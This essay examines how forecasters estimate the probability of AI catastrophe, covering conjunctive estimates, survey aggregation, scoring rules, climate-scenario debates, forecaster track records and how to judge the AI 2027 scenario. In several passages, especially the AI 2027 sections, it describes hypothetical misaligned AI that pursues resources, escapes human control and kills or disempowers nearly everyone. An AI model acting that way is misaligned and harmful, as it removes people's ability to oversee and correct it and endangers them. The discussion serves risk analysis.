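
People who expect little to happen soon also make conjunctive arguments. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, published by Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders in June 2023, multiplies ten probabilities to get 0.4%. It counts artificial general intelligence (AGI) as transformative if it can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. The paper forecasts a technology, not a catastrophe, but most stories of AI catastrophe require some very powerful technology first.

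| Step by 2043, given the earlier ones | Probability | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | Not reached |
| AGI learns faster than humans | 40% | Overtaken in much of programming and mathematics |
| Running it costs under $25 per hour of human-equivalent work | 16% | Overtaken for much work done on computers |
| Cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% | Not reached |
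| A massive expansion of chips and electricity | 46% | Under way |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% | Open until 2043 |
| No derailment by delays that AI itself causes | 90% | Open until 2043 |
| No derailment by war | 70% | Open until 2043 |
| No derailment by pandemics | 90% | Open until 2043 |
| No derailment by a severe depression | 95% | Open until 2043 |

None of the first five steps is strictly complete, because each concerns AI that can do nearly all valuable work, including manual work. But the cost step had by far the lowest probability on the list, and it now looks like the worst guess. If we count the first three steps as achieved, the remaining seven multiply to 10%, 26 times the original estimate. That estimate therefore depended heavily on software and running costs, where progress has been fastest, and its other steps have hardly been tested.

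Some readers accused Allyn-Feuer and Sanders of the multiple-stage fallacy as soon as their paper appeared. The fairest defence was that they had explicitly made every probability conditional on the earlier steps, and one of them said he had known about the fallacy when he wrote the paper. A critic can't establish that they were really estimating something other than those conditional probabilities. They may just have had different expectations from their critics.

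That defence clears them of an arithmetical mistake, but it doesn't show that 16% is a reasonable estimate. Once someone has the algorithms for an AI that could do nearly all valuable work, that AI can help design better chips and more efficient software, even if it is expensive to run at first. This should make cheap running costs, robots and a larger chip supply all more likely. Anyone defending 16% has to argue that this help would come too late or achieve too little by 2043.

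The 0.4% figure would also be the wrong first step in an estimate of catastrophe. Carlsmith's APS systems need to excel only at some tasks that bring power, and an AI could be very dangerous long before it could do a plumber's job for $25 an hour. The superforecasters drew a similar distinction, giving APS systems an 80% chance of existing by 2070 and AGI, under a different definition, a 40% chance.

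### How a survey at about 19% became 1.6%

Froolow's *'Dissolving' AI Risk* asked 42 people, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert, for their probabilities on a version of Carlsmith's steps. The questions were conditional on someone inventing AGI and set no deadline for the catastrophe. They also distinguished an AI that escapes control from one that people order to do harm.

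| Step, once AGI exists | Average answer |
|---|---|
| Strong incentives to build and use it | 97.2% |
| Safe versions much harder to build at first | 72.8% |
| No one deliberately gives it a catastrophic task | 62.5% |
| It gets the power to do a lot of damage | 85.1% |
| It permanently disempowers nearly everyone | 57.0% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% |
| Product | 18.7% |
| Same people, asked for the total directly | 23.2% |

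The last two rows are a small test of whether splitting a claim into steps lowers the estimate. It did, but only by about a fifth. Among the experts, the product was 29.6%, about a quarter below the direct answer of 39.1%. Froolow admitted that some of the survey's wording was loose, and people who had just answered the separate questions may have adjusted their totals to fit. Still, these gaps are far smaller than the errors that critics of the method sometimes describe.

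Froolow's headline figure was nevertheless 1.6%. He treated the spread of answers to each question as uncertainty about that step's true probability. His simulation repeatedly drew a value for every step and multiplied the values together. Because some respondents had given very low answers, most results fell below the average, and he concluded that the true risk was more likely than not under 3%.

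The mean is the right figure for a decision, as in the insurer's case, and the simulation does not lower it. When the draws for different steps are independent, the mean of the product equals the product of the means. So the fall from the survey's high figures to 1.6% comes from how Froolow summarised the uncertainty, not from his respondents becoming less worried.

Another problem with independent draws is that they can combine one person's pessimism about step 3 with another's optimism about step 5. In the table of Carlsmith's steps, pessimists and optimists tend to stay that way from one row to the next. Because the same outlook influences a person's estimates for several steps, the mean of the overall estimates is higher than the product of the mean estimates for each step.

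Froolow acknowledged that his result depends on one structural assumption, that the catastrophe requires every step to happen, like a row of weighted coins that must all come up heads. His result is much less striking without it. If AI could also cause the same catastrophe by an entirely separate route with a 2% chance, no draw could bring the total below 2%, however unlikely the steps of the main route.

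### The missing term

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, write out what a product of steps leaves out. Let C be a particular AI-caused disaster on the scale of civilisation, and let E be any permanent loss: human extinction, a collapse without recovery, or humanity's lasting loss of control over its future. Let Q be the probability that humanity avoids every such loss if C happens. Then

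P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C)

The first term is a chain of two steps, the disaster and the failure to recover from it. The second covers futures in which the permanent loss happens without that disaster. In their main example, institutions gradually hand over more and more decisions to AI until people have no realistic way to take them back. The equation is true by definition, and leaving out the second term means assuming it is zero.

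Sienicki and Sienicki give no numbers, but a made-up example shows how much the second term can matter. If C has a 10% chance of happening and humanity would avoid permanent loss in 80% of those cases, the first term is 2%. If the other 90% of futures carry a 3% chance of gradually losing control, the second term is 2.7%, so more than half of the 4.7% total risk comes from outside the chain.

Forecasters disagree widely about the size of this term. Carlsmith put it at one or two percentage points. Lifland, who later co-wrote AI 2027, reviewed Carlsmith's argument and gave 30% to the six steps by 2070, but 35–40% to an existential catastrophe involving AI in any way. Kokotajlo, AI 2027's lead author, gave the steps probabilities that multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%. He also worried about the multiple-stage fallacy, so part of the 21-point difference may correct for steps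 he thought he had rated too low. Bentham's Bulldog gives misuse alone a higher probability than the main chain.

### Swapping the inputs

Carlsmith, Soares and the superforecasters answered the same six questions, so we can easily see which answers matter by swapping them between estimates.

| Change to Carlsmith's figures | Joint probability |
|---|---|
| None | 5.1% |
| Superforecasters' answers for steps 1 to 3 | 10% |
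| Superforecasters' answers for steps 4 to 6 | 0.1% |
| Superforecasters' answer for step 5 only | 0.6% |
| Superforecasters' answer for step 6 only | 2.2% |
| Soares's answers for steps 3 to 5 | 40% |
| Bentham's Bulldog's 90% for step 1 | 7.1% |

The superforecasters are more pessimistic than Carlsmith about whether people will build dangerous AI, and substituting their answers to the first three steps doubles his estimate. Their overall estimate is lower than his mainly because they expect the world to contain the damage, and so give step 5 a probability of only 5%. Soares is at the other extreme on that step. People in this dispute would therefore do best to study how disasters grow or get stopped, and to spend less time arguing about when powerful AI will arrive.

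Definitions matter less here, but letting step 6 depend on the superforecasters' view of what counts as a catastrophe still cuts the answer by more than half. Dates have a smaller effect in this case. Bentham's Bulldog set no deadline for building the AI, and replacing Carlsmith's 65% by 2070 with his 90% raises Carlsmith's total to 7.1%. The two estimates therefore differ by more than 5% and 2.6% suggest, since the lower one covers a much longer period. The substitution is rough, because a later arrival could also change the other steps. Soares thought humanity's chances would be much better if AGI came after 2070.

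Changing both the date and the definition of catastrophe can affect estimates more than changing either alone. For *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together people who were concerned about AI and sceptics. The two groups stayed roughly 20 percentage points apart on the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100. But when asked whether AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a median of 30% and the concerned group 40%. Many of the sceptics evidently saw a substantial risk of serious harm, but later or of a different kind. The groups also looked for questions that would be settled soon and might bring their estimates for 2100 closer together. They expected one of the best questions they found to narrow the gap by about one percentage point.

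## Can a detailed scenario be given a meaningful probability?

Estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe run from 0.00002% to more than 77% for the same six steps, so a reader may doubt that any of them is meaningful. There are three separate reasons for doubt. The event may be too vague for anyone to say whether it happened, there may be hardly any evidence to favour one number over another, or there may be no way to tell whether the forecaster is any good. Human extinction by 2100, for example, is a fairly clear event, but the evidence about it is thin, and nobody would be left to score the forecasts if it happened.

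### Exact story, core chain and outcome

A probability for a scenario can refer to three different events. The first is the exact story, in which every detail happens as written. The second is the core chain, in which the steps that the ending depends on happen, even if other details differ. The third is the outcome, in which the ending happens by any route.

Suppose a scenario has a named company automating its AI research in March 2029. Its staff go on strike that summer, and by the end of 2030 its AI, which is misaligned, has escaped human control. One forecaster might give these probabilities:

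| Reading | What has to happen | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Exact story | The core chain, and also the right month (10%), the right company (30%) and the strike (5%) | 0.006% |
| Core chain | Some company automates AI research by the end of 2029 (40%), its AI is misaligned (50%), and the AI escapes control by the end of 2030 (20%) | 4% |
| Outcome | AI escapes human control by the end of 2030, through the core chain (4%) or some other way (6%) | 10% |

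Each bracketed percentage for a step or detail is conditional on the earlier ones being true. The outcome is about 1,700 times as likely as the exact story, and a forecaster can hold all three numbers without contradiction. Two people may therefore agree on every number even if one calls the scenario practically impossible, meaning the exact story, and the other calls it a serious danger, meaning the outcome.

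A story specified in every detail has a probability of zero. *Methods to Address Uncertainty in Forecasting Future Values* (2013), a workshop background note from the Center for Climate and Energy Decision Making, explains this for forecasts drawn as a single curve, such as electricity sales in every future year. The curve is one of infinitely many, so its probability is zero, but a band around it has a probability above zero. A written story is more like a narrow band because it leaves most details unspecified. Its probability is above zero, but depends heavily on how closely events must match the story to count.

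Defining an outcome precisely can make a forecast less relevant. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) discuss a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about whether machines would reach "intelligence parity" with humans before 2040. More than 1,300 forecasters had put the chance at 96%. The question defined parity as performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the 96% but thought the definition made the question nearly useless for policy.

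### Bets and scores for events that happen once

Bayesians treat probabilities as degrees of belief, so they think a person can have a probability for any well-defined event, including one that can happen only once. Bets give the number a practical meaning. A forecaster who gives an event a 10% chance should think 10 cents is a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if it happens. Nobody could collect winnings after human extinction, but a pessimist can still bet on it by borrowing money from a sceptic today and promising to repay more if humanity survives to 2035.

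Scoring rules reward forecasters for reporting what they believe. The Brier score is the square of the difference between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a 30% chance. If she reports 30%, she expects a score of 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21. If she reports 10% or 50%, she expects 0.25.

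We can learn a lot about a forecaster by checking her probabilities against the outcomes of a hundred different one-off events, though little from just one. If her probabilities are well calibrated, about 30% of the events to which she gives a 30% chance will happen. Narayanan and Kapoor largely accept this, and say their objection to AI forecasts is empirical.

### Is there evidence behind the number?

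Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government needs to justify its policies to the people they burden, so forecasters have to be able to justify any probability the government uses. An insurer can point to past accidents among similar drivers. Astronomers estimating the risk from asteroids can combine thousands of observed small impacts with a physical model of larger ones. Narayanan and Kapoor find nothing comparable for extinction through AI. The Industrial Revolution and the extinction of other animals provide very little evidence about whether people would lose control of a superintelligence.

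In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal makes a similar point about deaths caused by AI so far. A trend fitted to those deaths would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but it would describe today's AI and not the future systems that people worry about.

Narayanan and Kapoor also point to how widely the estimates vary. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts gave a median chance of 3% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the middle half of their answers ran from 0.25% to 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%. The participants spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

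A good track record could be a reason to trust a forecaster who can't explain a probability. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that mistakes about rare events barely affect ordinary scores. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. The first always reports it, and the second reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower. If each forecasts a different set of events, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 100%, it would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the first gets the better Brier score.

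That number is so large because events with a chance below 1% make up only a hundredth of the total. A test that used only rare events would need far fewer. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events whose true probability is one in a million. Almost certainly none of them will happen, but if the 1% estimates were right, there would be only a 5% chance of seeing none. Such a test can therefore show whether someone overestimates the chance of rare events in general, but not whether someone who passes is also good at judging the risk of extinction from AI, which is unlike anything on the test.

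Evidence is also scarcer for some steps of a scenario than for others. Researchers have years of data on computing power and test scores, and they can run experiments on whether today's models deceive people. Nobody has data on how a contest between humanity and a superintelligence would go. Estimates of Carlsmith's six steps fit this pattern, with some of the widest disagreement over whether a disaster would spread until it disempowered everyone.

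Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should choose policies that are worthwhile across a range of risk estimates, even if the risk is negligible, and should reject restrictions on AI development. A commenter on their essay asked why the policies should not also have to be worthwhile if the risk is high. The commenter also noticed that they say restrictions are likely to increase the risk, which is hard to know if nobody can estimate it. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on whoever wants to limit people's freedom, which is a defensible political principle but doesn't show that the risk is low.

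### Ranges for what nobody knows

Some researchers would describe a scenario's likelihood with more than one number. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, imagines a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides. One has a star and two are blank. You know of one star, so the evidence supports a star to a degree of 1/6, which Lohn calls Belief. At most four sides could have stars, so the Plausibility of a star is 4/6. If you assume that the hidden sides resemble the ones you have seen, the probability is 1/3. The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 measures your ignorance, and looking at the other sides would close it.

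Two experts who both put the risk of AI catastrophe at 25% may therefore mean very different things. In Lohn's example, one expert claims to know the odds, with a Belief and a Plausibility of 25%. The other has a Belief of 0.1% and a Plausibility of 99.7%, which amounts to saying that the odds are almost entirely unknown. A policymaker should want to know which kind of estimate an expert is giving, since research could change the second expert's mind much more easily.

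Ranges can become too wide to guide anyone, particularly for a long chain. If each of six steps has a probability between 40% and 80%, given that the earlier ones occur, the joint probability is between 0.4% and 26%. A government may find a precaution worth paying for at 26% but not at 0.4%.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

A very small probability raises a different problem, because the reasoning behind it might contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That is the chance if the report's argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the soundness of the argument. Then

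P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The second term is then one in a million, so the total risk is about a thousand times the report's estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

The error rate may be higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model of medical journals which implied that between 0.1% and 1% of papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. In hospitals, where staff have strong reasons to be careful, 1–2% of drug administrations involved a dosing error.

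The same reasoning applies to Thorstad's 0.00002%, the lowest of the reviewers' estimates. If there is a 1% chance that his argument is badly wrong, and a 1% risk of catastrophe in that case, the total risk is about 0.01%, or 500 times his figure. The same correction would barely change an estimate of 10%, and it would lower an estimate of 99.9%.

Allowing for the chance that the critic's argument is wrong also raises the probability of an exact story much less than that of an outcome. A story that includes a strike in a particular summer remains very improbable even if the critic's theory of AI is wrong, so P(X | not A) is tiny as well. Someone who calculates a one in a million chance for an exact story could easily be right. Justifying the same figure for AI escaping control by any route would require an argument with almost no chance of error.

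### The dispute over climate scenarios

Scenario planners often don't assign probabilities to their scenarios. *Useful Global-Change Scenarios* (Parson, 2008) recounts that modern scenarios grew out of war games, and that analysts began applying them to political crises during the Cold War. Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, made the method famous by working through how a nuclear war might unfold. In the early 1970s, Pierre Wack's team at the oil company Shell used scenarios to prepare managers for a sharp rise in oil prices. The aim was to get people to think through situations they had not considered, which a scenario can do even if it is unlikely.

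Climate scientists argued about whether this approach suited a public forecast. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, published 40 scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions up to 2100, grouped into four storylines. One storyline described fast economic growth with new technology spreading quickly, and another described a divided world with a large population. The writing team gave none of the scenarios a probability and called them all "equally sound". It chose four storylines partly because an even number has no middle one for readers to take as the most likely. It also left out surprises and disasters.

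In *What is 'dangerous' climate change?*, Schneider (2001) objected that people must assess how likely global warming is before they can combat it. Two members of the scenario team, Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001), replied two months later in the same journal, *Nature*, with *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate*. They wanted researchers to study all the potential outcomes instead of guessing which was most likely.

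The IPCC (2007) later summarised the two sides in its *Fourth Assessment Report*. Schneider's side held that if experts did not provide probabilities, decision-makers would make up their own, without the techniques experts use to control known biases. The other side held that the uncertainty was too deep for probabilities because people did not know, or could not agree on, how the whole system worked, so expert probabilities might misrepresent how little anyone knew.

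Schneider's worry soon proved justified. In July 2001, the month of the reply, two climate scientists published a probability range for future warming. They needed probabilities for the emissions scenarios, so they treated 35 of them as equally likely, although the scenarios' creators had never claimed they were.

In 2008 Granger Morgan and David Keith, who study energy and climate policy, criticised the storylines themselves. They argued that adding detail to a storyline makes it seem more probable to most people and makes it harder to think of other ways to reach the same result. A few vivid stories, meant to open people's minds and guard against overconfidence, could instead leave them too confident about a narrow range of futures. This criticism combines the conjunction fallacy with the neglect of other routes.

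Parson defended the planners' practice of leaving out probabilities in its original setting. A probability for a complex story is very hard to work out, and managers who help to write the story hardly need one. Emissions scenarios were different, because they mainly provided a quantity and were used by thousands of people who had no part in writing them. The teams that wrote them had refused to say even whether emissions were more likely to fall in the middle of the range than at its edges. Parson thought that calling a scenario "plausible" already implied a judgement of probability, and that stating this judgement openly would let a team include an extreme case without seeming to predict it.

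One compromise was to assign probabilities within each storyline but not to the storylines themselves. Van Vuuren, de Vries and colleagues did this in *Conditional probabilistic estimates of 21st century greenhouse gas emissions* (2008) and found that, without climate policy, total emissions over the century could range from 800 to 2,500 billion tonnes of carbon. A writer of AI scenarios could likewise give probabilities that assume, for instance, that AI research is automated by 2029, and let readers supply their own odds for that.

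### Choosing without agreeing on a number

Robust decision making, a method developed at RAND, starts from the choices people face. *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers* (Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues, 2004) contrasts it with the usual approach, in which analysts agree on probabilities and then look for the best policy. In robust decision making, a computer tests a proposed policy against thousands of possible futures and sorts them into those where the policy does well and those where it fails. Analysts then look for cheap ways to protect against the failures, and ask how likely the remaining failures would have to be for another policy to be better.

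This last question is often much easier to answer than "What is the probability?" Suppose a precaution costs $10 million and would halve the chance of a $1 billion loss. It is worth buying if the chance of the loss without it is above 2%. Two people who put that chance at 5% and 77% can therefore agree to buy the precaution without resolving their disagreement about the probability.

Lempert and colleagues admit that their method also requires judgement, since analysts choose which futures and policies to examine. The method helps least with choices that demand the greatest sacrifices. A long pause in AI development might be justified at a 20% risk of catastrophe but not at 0.1%, and taking easier precautions doesn't remove the need to decide which figure is closer.

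### How accurate are AI forecasters?

No one can yet score forecasts of AI catastrophe by 2100, but many forecasts of smaller steps can now be checked. Epoch AI, a research organisation, analysed a survey in which 421 people predicted the state of AI at the end of 2025. Most respondents were early in their careers. Half expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030, and three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would lead to an extremely bad outcome.

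| Measure | Before | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine learning research problems (human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real software problems | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench: professional hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 25% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 41% |
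| Yearly rate of revenue at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters did well on most of the tests but worse on effects in the wider world, where they expected too little revenue and too much public concern. They also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its own risk rating for biological, chemical and nuclear dangers to "high", which it did. One such result doesn't make 30% a bad forecast. The survey's question about the persuasion rating was clear, but it became impossible to judge because OpenAI dropped persuasion from its list of risks.

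People who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well on short-term forecasts as those who expected them later, so short-term accuracy did not help to decide which group was right about the longer term.

Todd (2026) made a wider comparison in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scoring several groups' forecasts over 18 months. Nearly all had expected slower progress than occurred. Superforecasters and the general public were furthest off, AI experts did better, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. In August 2025 Todd had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most forecasts. AI reached 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined yearly revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion in July.

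The largest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent did not expect AI to solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize, until about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027.

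Todd graded his own forecasts along with other people's, and he chose which ones to include. Still, the forecasts that were wrong about AI's abilities mostly underestimated them, and errors in the same direction compound along a chain of steps. Someone who was too pessimistic about each technical step would have given the whole chain far too low a probability. But most forecasters expected little effect on employment or economic output by now, and Todd thinks they were right.

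A record on short-term questions also can't settle who is right about extinction. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, compared the accuracy of participants in the institute's 2022 tournament on questions that had since been resolved. Superforecasters and experts, whose median estimates of extinction risk differed by a factor of eight, were almost equally accurate on these questions. Both did much better than educated members of the public, but neither beat simple algorithms.

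### Linking near events to a distant outcome

A conditional tree connects a distant outcome to nearer events that would change its probability. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues asked 21 experts and three superforecasters which events would most change their minds about AI causing human extinction by 2100. They turned the answers into 75 precise questions. One was whether, by 2030, AI systems would do something like freeze the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for more than a year. Eight skilled forecasters then estimated the chance of each event, and the chance of extinction with and without it.

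These numbers have to be consistent with each other. Suppose a forecaster gives extinction a 10% chance and a particular warning event a 20% chance. If the event would raise her estimate of extinction to 30%, its absence must lower that estimate to 5%, because 20% × 30% + 80% × 5% = 10%. A question is informative if the answer is likely to change her estimate by a lot, so asking about an event that would alarm her but almost certainly won't happen is of little use.

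Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting sites. The best question in the comparison, about AI causing deaths on a large scale and governments responding badly, still had only 6.3% of the maximum possible value. The popular question about machines matching human intelligence had 0.14%. The exact figures mean little because they come from eight forecasters' quick guesses about very unlikely events, but it seems that no single event in the next few years would settle the argument for these forecasters.

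The method allows a partial check on people whose main forecast can't be tested for decades. If the warning event happens and the forecaster stays at 10%, either she has changed her mind about what the event means or her 30% was never a real estimate. McCaslin and colleagues propose to check this in 2030, when the first questions come due.

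## What would count as AI 2027 coming true, and how likely did its authors think it was?

Suppose companies automate AI research in 2029 and a misaligned superintelligence kills nearly everyone in 2033, but nobody steals model weights along the way. The exact story of AI 2027 would be false, but its core chain of events and its outcome would have happened a few years late. The authors gave probabilities for several parts of the story, so readers need to know which event each probability refers to.

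### Which steps the ending needs

The table sorts the twelve numbered steps by what they contribute to the race ending, in which almost everyone dies.

| Role | Steps | What could change without changing the ending |
|---|---|---|
| The ending depends on it | 7 and 8 (AI takes over AI research), 9 (the AI is misaligned), 10 (the company keeps using it), 11 (superintelligence) | The months, the company, the leak and the 6–4 vote |
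| Another event could replace it | 4 (China's national project), 6 (the theft) | The source of the pressure to keep going |
| Only sets the date | 1 (early agents), 2 (giant datacentres), 3 (research 50% faster) | How soon AI can take over the research |
| Decoration | 5 (share prices, job losses, the protest) | All of it |
| The ending itself | 12 | The weapon and the year |

Steps 4 and 6 are the hardest to classify, because a close American rival might put the same pressure on the committee as DeepCent does.

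The numbered steps also leave out how a superintelligence would gain enough control over the economy to survive without people. Lifland told AXRP that the team considers the result overdetermined once misaligned AIs run everything and everyone defers to them, so the biological weapon is just the method they chose to describe.

Other details make the story concrete. The footnotes to *AI 2027* specify that OpenBrain's secret project has 200 company researchers and 50 government officials, and name the type of contract that pays for it. The authors were "not at all confident" that this type of contract was the most likely choice. Some of these details are also real forecasts. The *AI 2027* team stood by its prediction that only 4% of Americans would name AI in Gallup's 2027 poll on the country's most important problem. A wrong figure would count against the team's judgement, but it wouldn't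 by itself make the scenario's ending less likely.

A critic can reject many of the scenario's details and still expect its outcome. In MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, Harms doubted that one company would have a clear lead, that China would have stolen Agent-2 by February 2027, and that Agent-4 would exist by that September. But he agreed that humanity would probably be effectively dead within about six years, and he thought 2028 was the most likely year for losing control, only slightly later than in the scenario.

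The slowdown ending shares the first ten steps apart from the result of the vote, so events could follow AI 2027 closely and still leave humanity alive and rich.

The *AI 2027* team made a bet with Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher, that doesn't require deciding which details count. Judges will compare *AI 2027*'s accuracy as of April 2028 with that of Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario. The team wins $800 if the new scenario is as accurate and loses $100 if it isn't, so the bet is worth taking if the team puts its chance of winning above one in nine. The team joked in a blog post that even at these odds it was giving money away to Kulveit.

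### The likeliest year and the median

The authors called the scenario their "best guess", but they did not expect events to move as fast as it describes. Scott Alexander's answer to whether they did, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, was "Sort of no". During the project, Kokotajlo's median estimate for the intelligence explosion, the period when AI rapidly improves itself, had moved from 2027 to 2028. The team kept 2027 because it was still the single year he thought most likely, and because changing the story would have been annoying. The authors' median estimates for AGI ranged from 2028 to 2035, according to the *Footnotes*.

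The mode is the most likely date for an event, and the median is the date by which it has a 50% chance of having happened. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, and spreads the remaining 45% thinly over later years. The mode is 2027, even though the forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance that AGI won't arrive that year. The median is 2029, when the total passes 50%. Forecasts of new technology often have this shape, because an invention can arrive only a little earlier than expected but may take decades longer.

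Confusing the mode with the median can make forecasters seem to have changed their minds more than they have. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project complained that several newspapers had compared its old mode with its new medians. Kokotajlo's median for AGI did move later, from 2028 in April 2025 to about 2030 that November.

The same problem arises with choices other than dates. The team had little idea what goals a misaligned AI would have, but they had to choose specific ones to make the story as plausible as possible at its level of detail. They had the AI want things like knowledge and resources, which help with almost any other aim, for their own sake. In August 2026 Lifland recalled on AXRP that they had given this possibility a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%.

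The percentages in *AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025) look much higher. Kokotajlo and Lifland each gave 50%, and Larsen 80%, to a category that includes these goals. But the category also covers other goals that happen to go along with success in training, and a goal only had to "feature prominently" in Agent-3's behaviour to count. Several kinds of goal could do so at once, so each author's answers add up to more than 100%.

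Neither figure belongs in a calculation for the core chain. The ending requires an AI whose goals lead it to turn on people, and many different goals could do that. Multiplying the chain's probability by 10–20% for the story's specific goals gives the probability of something closer to the exact story.

Which outcome is most likely can depend on how finely a writer divides the alternatives. Suppose an AI has a 30% chance of being aligned and a 10% chance of each of seven kinds of misalignment. Aligned is the most likely single outcome, but the AI has a 70% chance of being misaligned. A writer who always picks the most likely option will describe a misaligned AI if they choose between "aligned" and "misaligned" before picking specific goals, but an aligned AI if they choose among all eight outcomes at once.

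### Why the plot is so smooth

AI 2027 covers the 33 months from its publication in April 2025 to the end of 2027. If a major shock has an independent 3% chance of happening each month, as in Lifland's example, the chance of no shock is 0.97³³, or about 37%. The chance that the only shock comes in a particular month, such as June 2026, is 1.1%. The path with no shocks is therefore by far the most likely single path, even though there is a 63% chance of at least one shock.

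The most likely number of shocks, regardless of when they happen, is one, at slightly over 37%, because a single shock could fall in any of 33 months. A typical future is therefore less smooth than the most likely path. But an author writing about a typical future has to put the shock in a particular month, which makes that exact story much less probable.

Harms called the plot "unrealistically smooth" for this reason. He thought the team had fallen into the planning fallacy by asking for the most plausible next event at every point. His examples of shocks included a war over Taiwan, a terrorist attack and the discovery that an important chief executive was a criminal. Some surprises, such as a hardware breakthrough, could speed AI up, but he thought others could slow it down by more. He put the typical version of the story around 2030 or 2031, and predicted that people would look back on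 AI 2027 as too fast because some unlikely event had happened anyway.

The authors largely accepted this. A reader had written an alternative in which a market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protest delay the intelligence explosion. The *AI 2027* team replied that if three such shocks each have a 30% chance, none of them makes it into the story, but at least one will probably happen (the chance is 66% if they are independent). This was partly why the authors' medians were later than their modes.

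Lifland agreed that the story had too few strange events. He told AXRP that each extra one would have given critics something else to call improbable, and that they would probably have been right about that event. The lack of strange events is therefore a good reason to expect delays, but weak evidence against the ending, unless such events would also change whether AI is misaligned or whether people keep using it.

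### How the simulations produced dates

The team published several supplements with forecasts and explanations alongside the story, but they did not write the story by running a model and describing its output. Lifland told AXRP that they put the computing forecast into the story almost directly, but used the forecasts of dates mainly to explain their reasoning. They finished those forecasts late, when moving the plot by a year would have taken a lot of work.

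In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimated when a company would have a superhuman coder, as in step 7. They assumed no large catastrophe, deliberate slowdown or serious supply disruption, so their simulations left out many of the shocks that Harms had in mind.

Their simpler method uses an AI's "time horizon", a measure devised by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. The best model in METR's data in early 2025 had an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes, meaning it succeeded 80% of the time at tasks that take a skilled person 15 minutes. The simulation draws random values for how long the horizon must become, how quickly it doubles and whether the doublings speed up. It then adds time for making the AI fast and cheap enough, allows for AI's help with research, and calculates a date. Repeating this thousands of times gives a spread of dates.

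The other method starts with the date when AI matches the best human experts on RE-Bench, a test of machine learning research. It then adds the time needed to cross seven gaps between the test and real work, such as handling huge codebases and working without clear feedback. Lifland's medians for the gaps add up to about 42 months at the 2024 rate of progress. The simulation treats the sizes of the gaps as correlated, since whatever makes one hard to cross probably makes the others hard too. It then shortens the total to account for AI speeding up the research along the way.

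The table shows April 2025 forecasts of when a superhuman coder would arrive. Each forecast has a median year and a range that the forecasters thought had an 80% chance of containing the actual year. The third column combines the answers of three professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch.

| Forecast | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon model | 2027 (2025 to 2039) | 2027 (2025 to 2033) | None |
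| Benchmarks-and-gaps model | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025 to 2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
| Overall judgement | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026 to 2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

The last row also accounts for events outside the models. *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast* explains that the FutureSearch forecasters added about a year because governments might intervene, China might invade Taiwan, or leading companies might stumble. Lifland's overall median was three years later than the date in the story he helped write.

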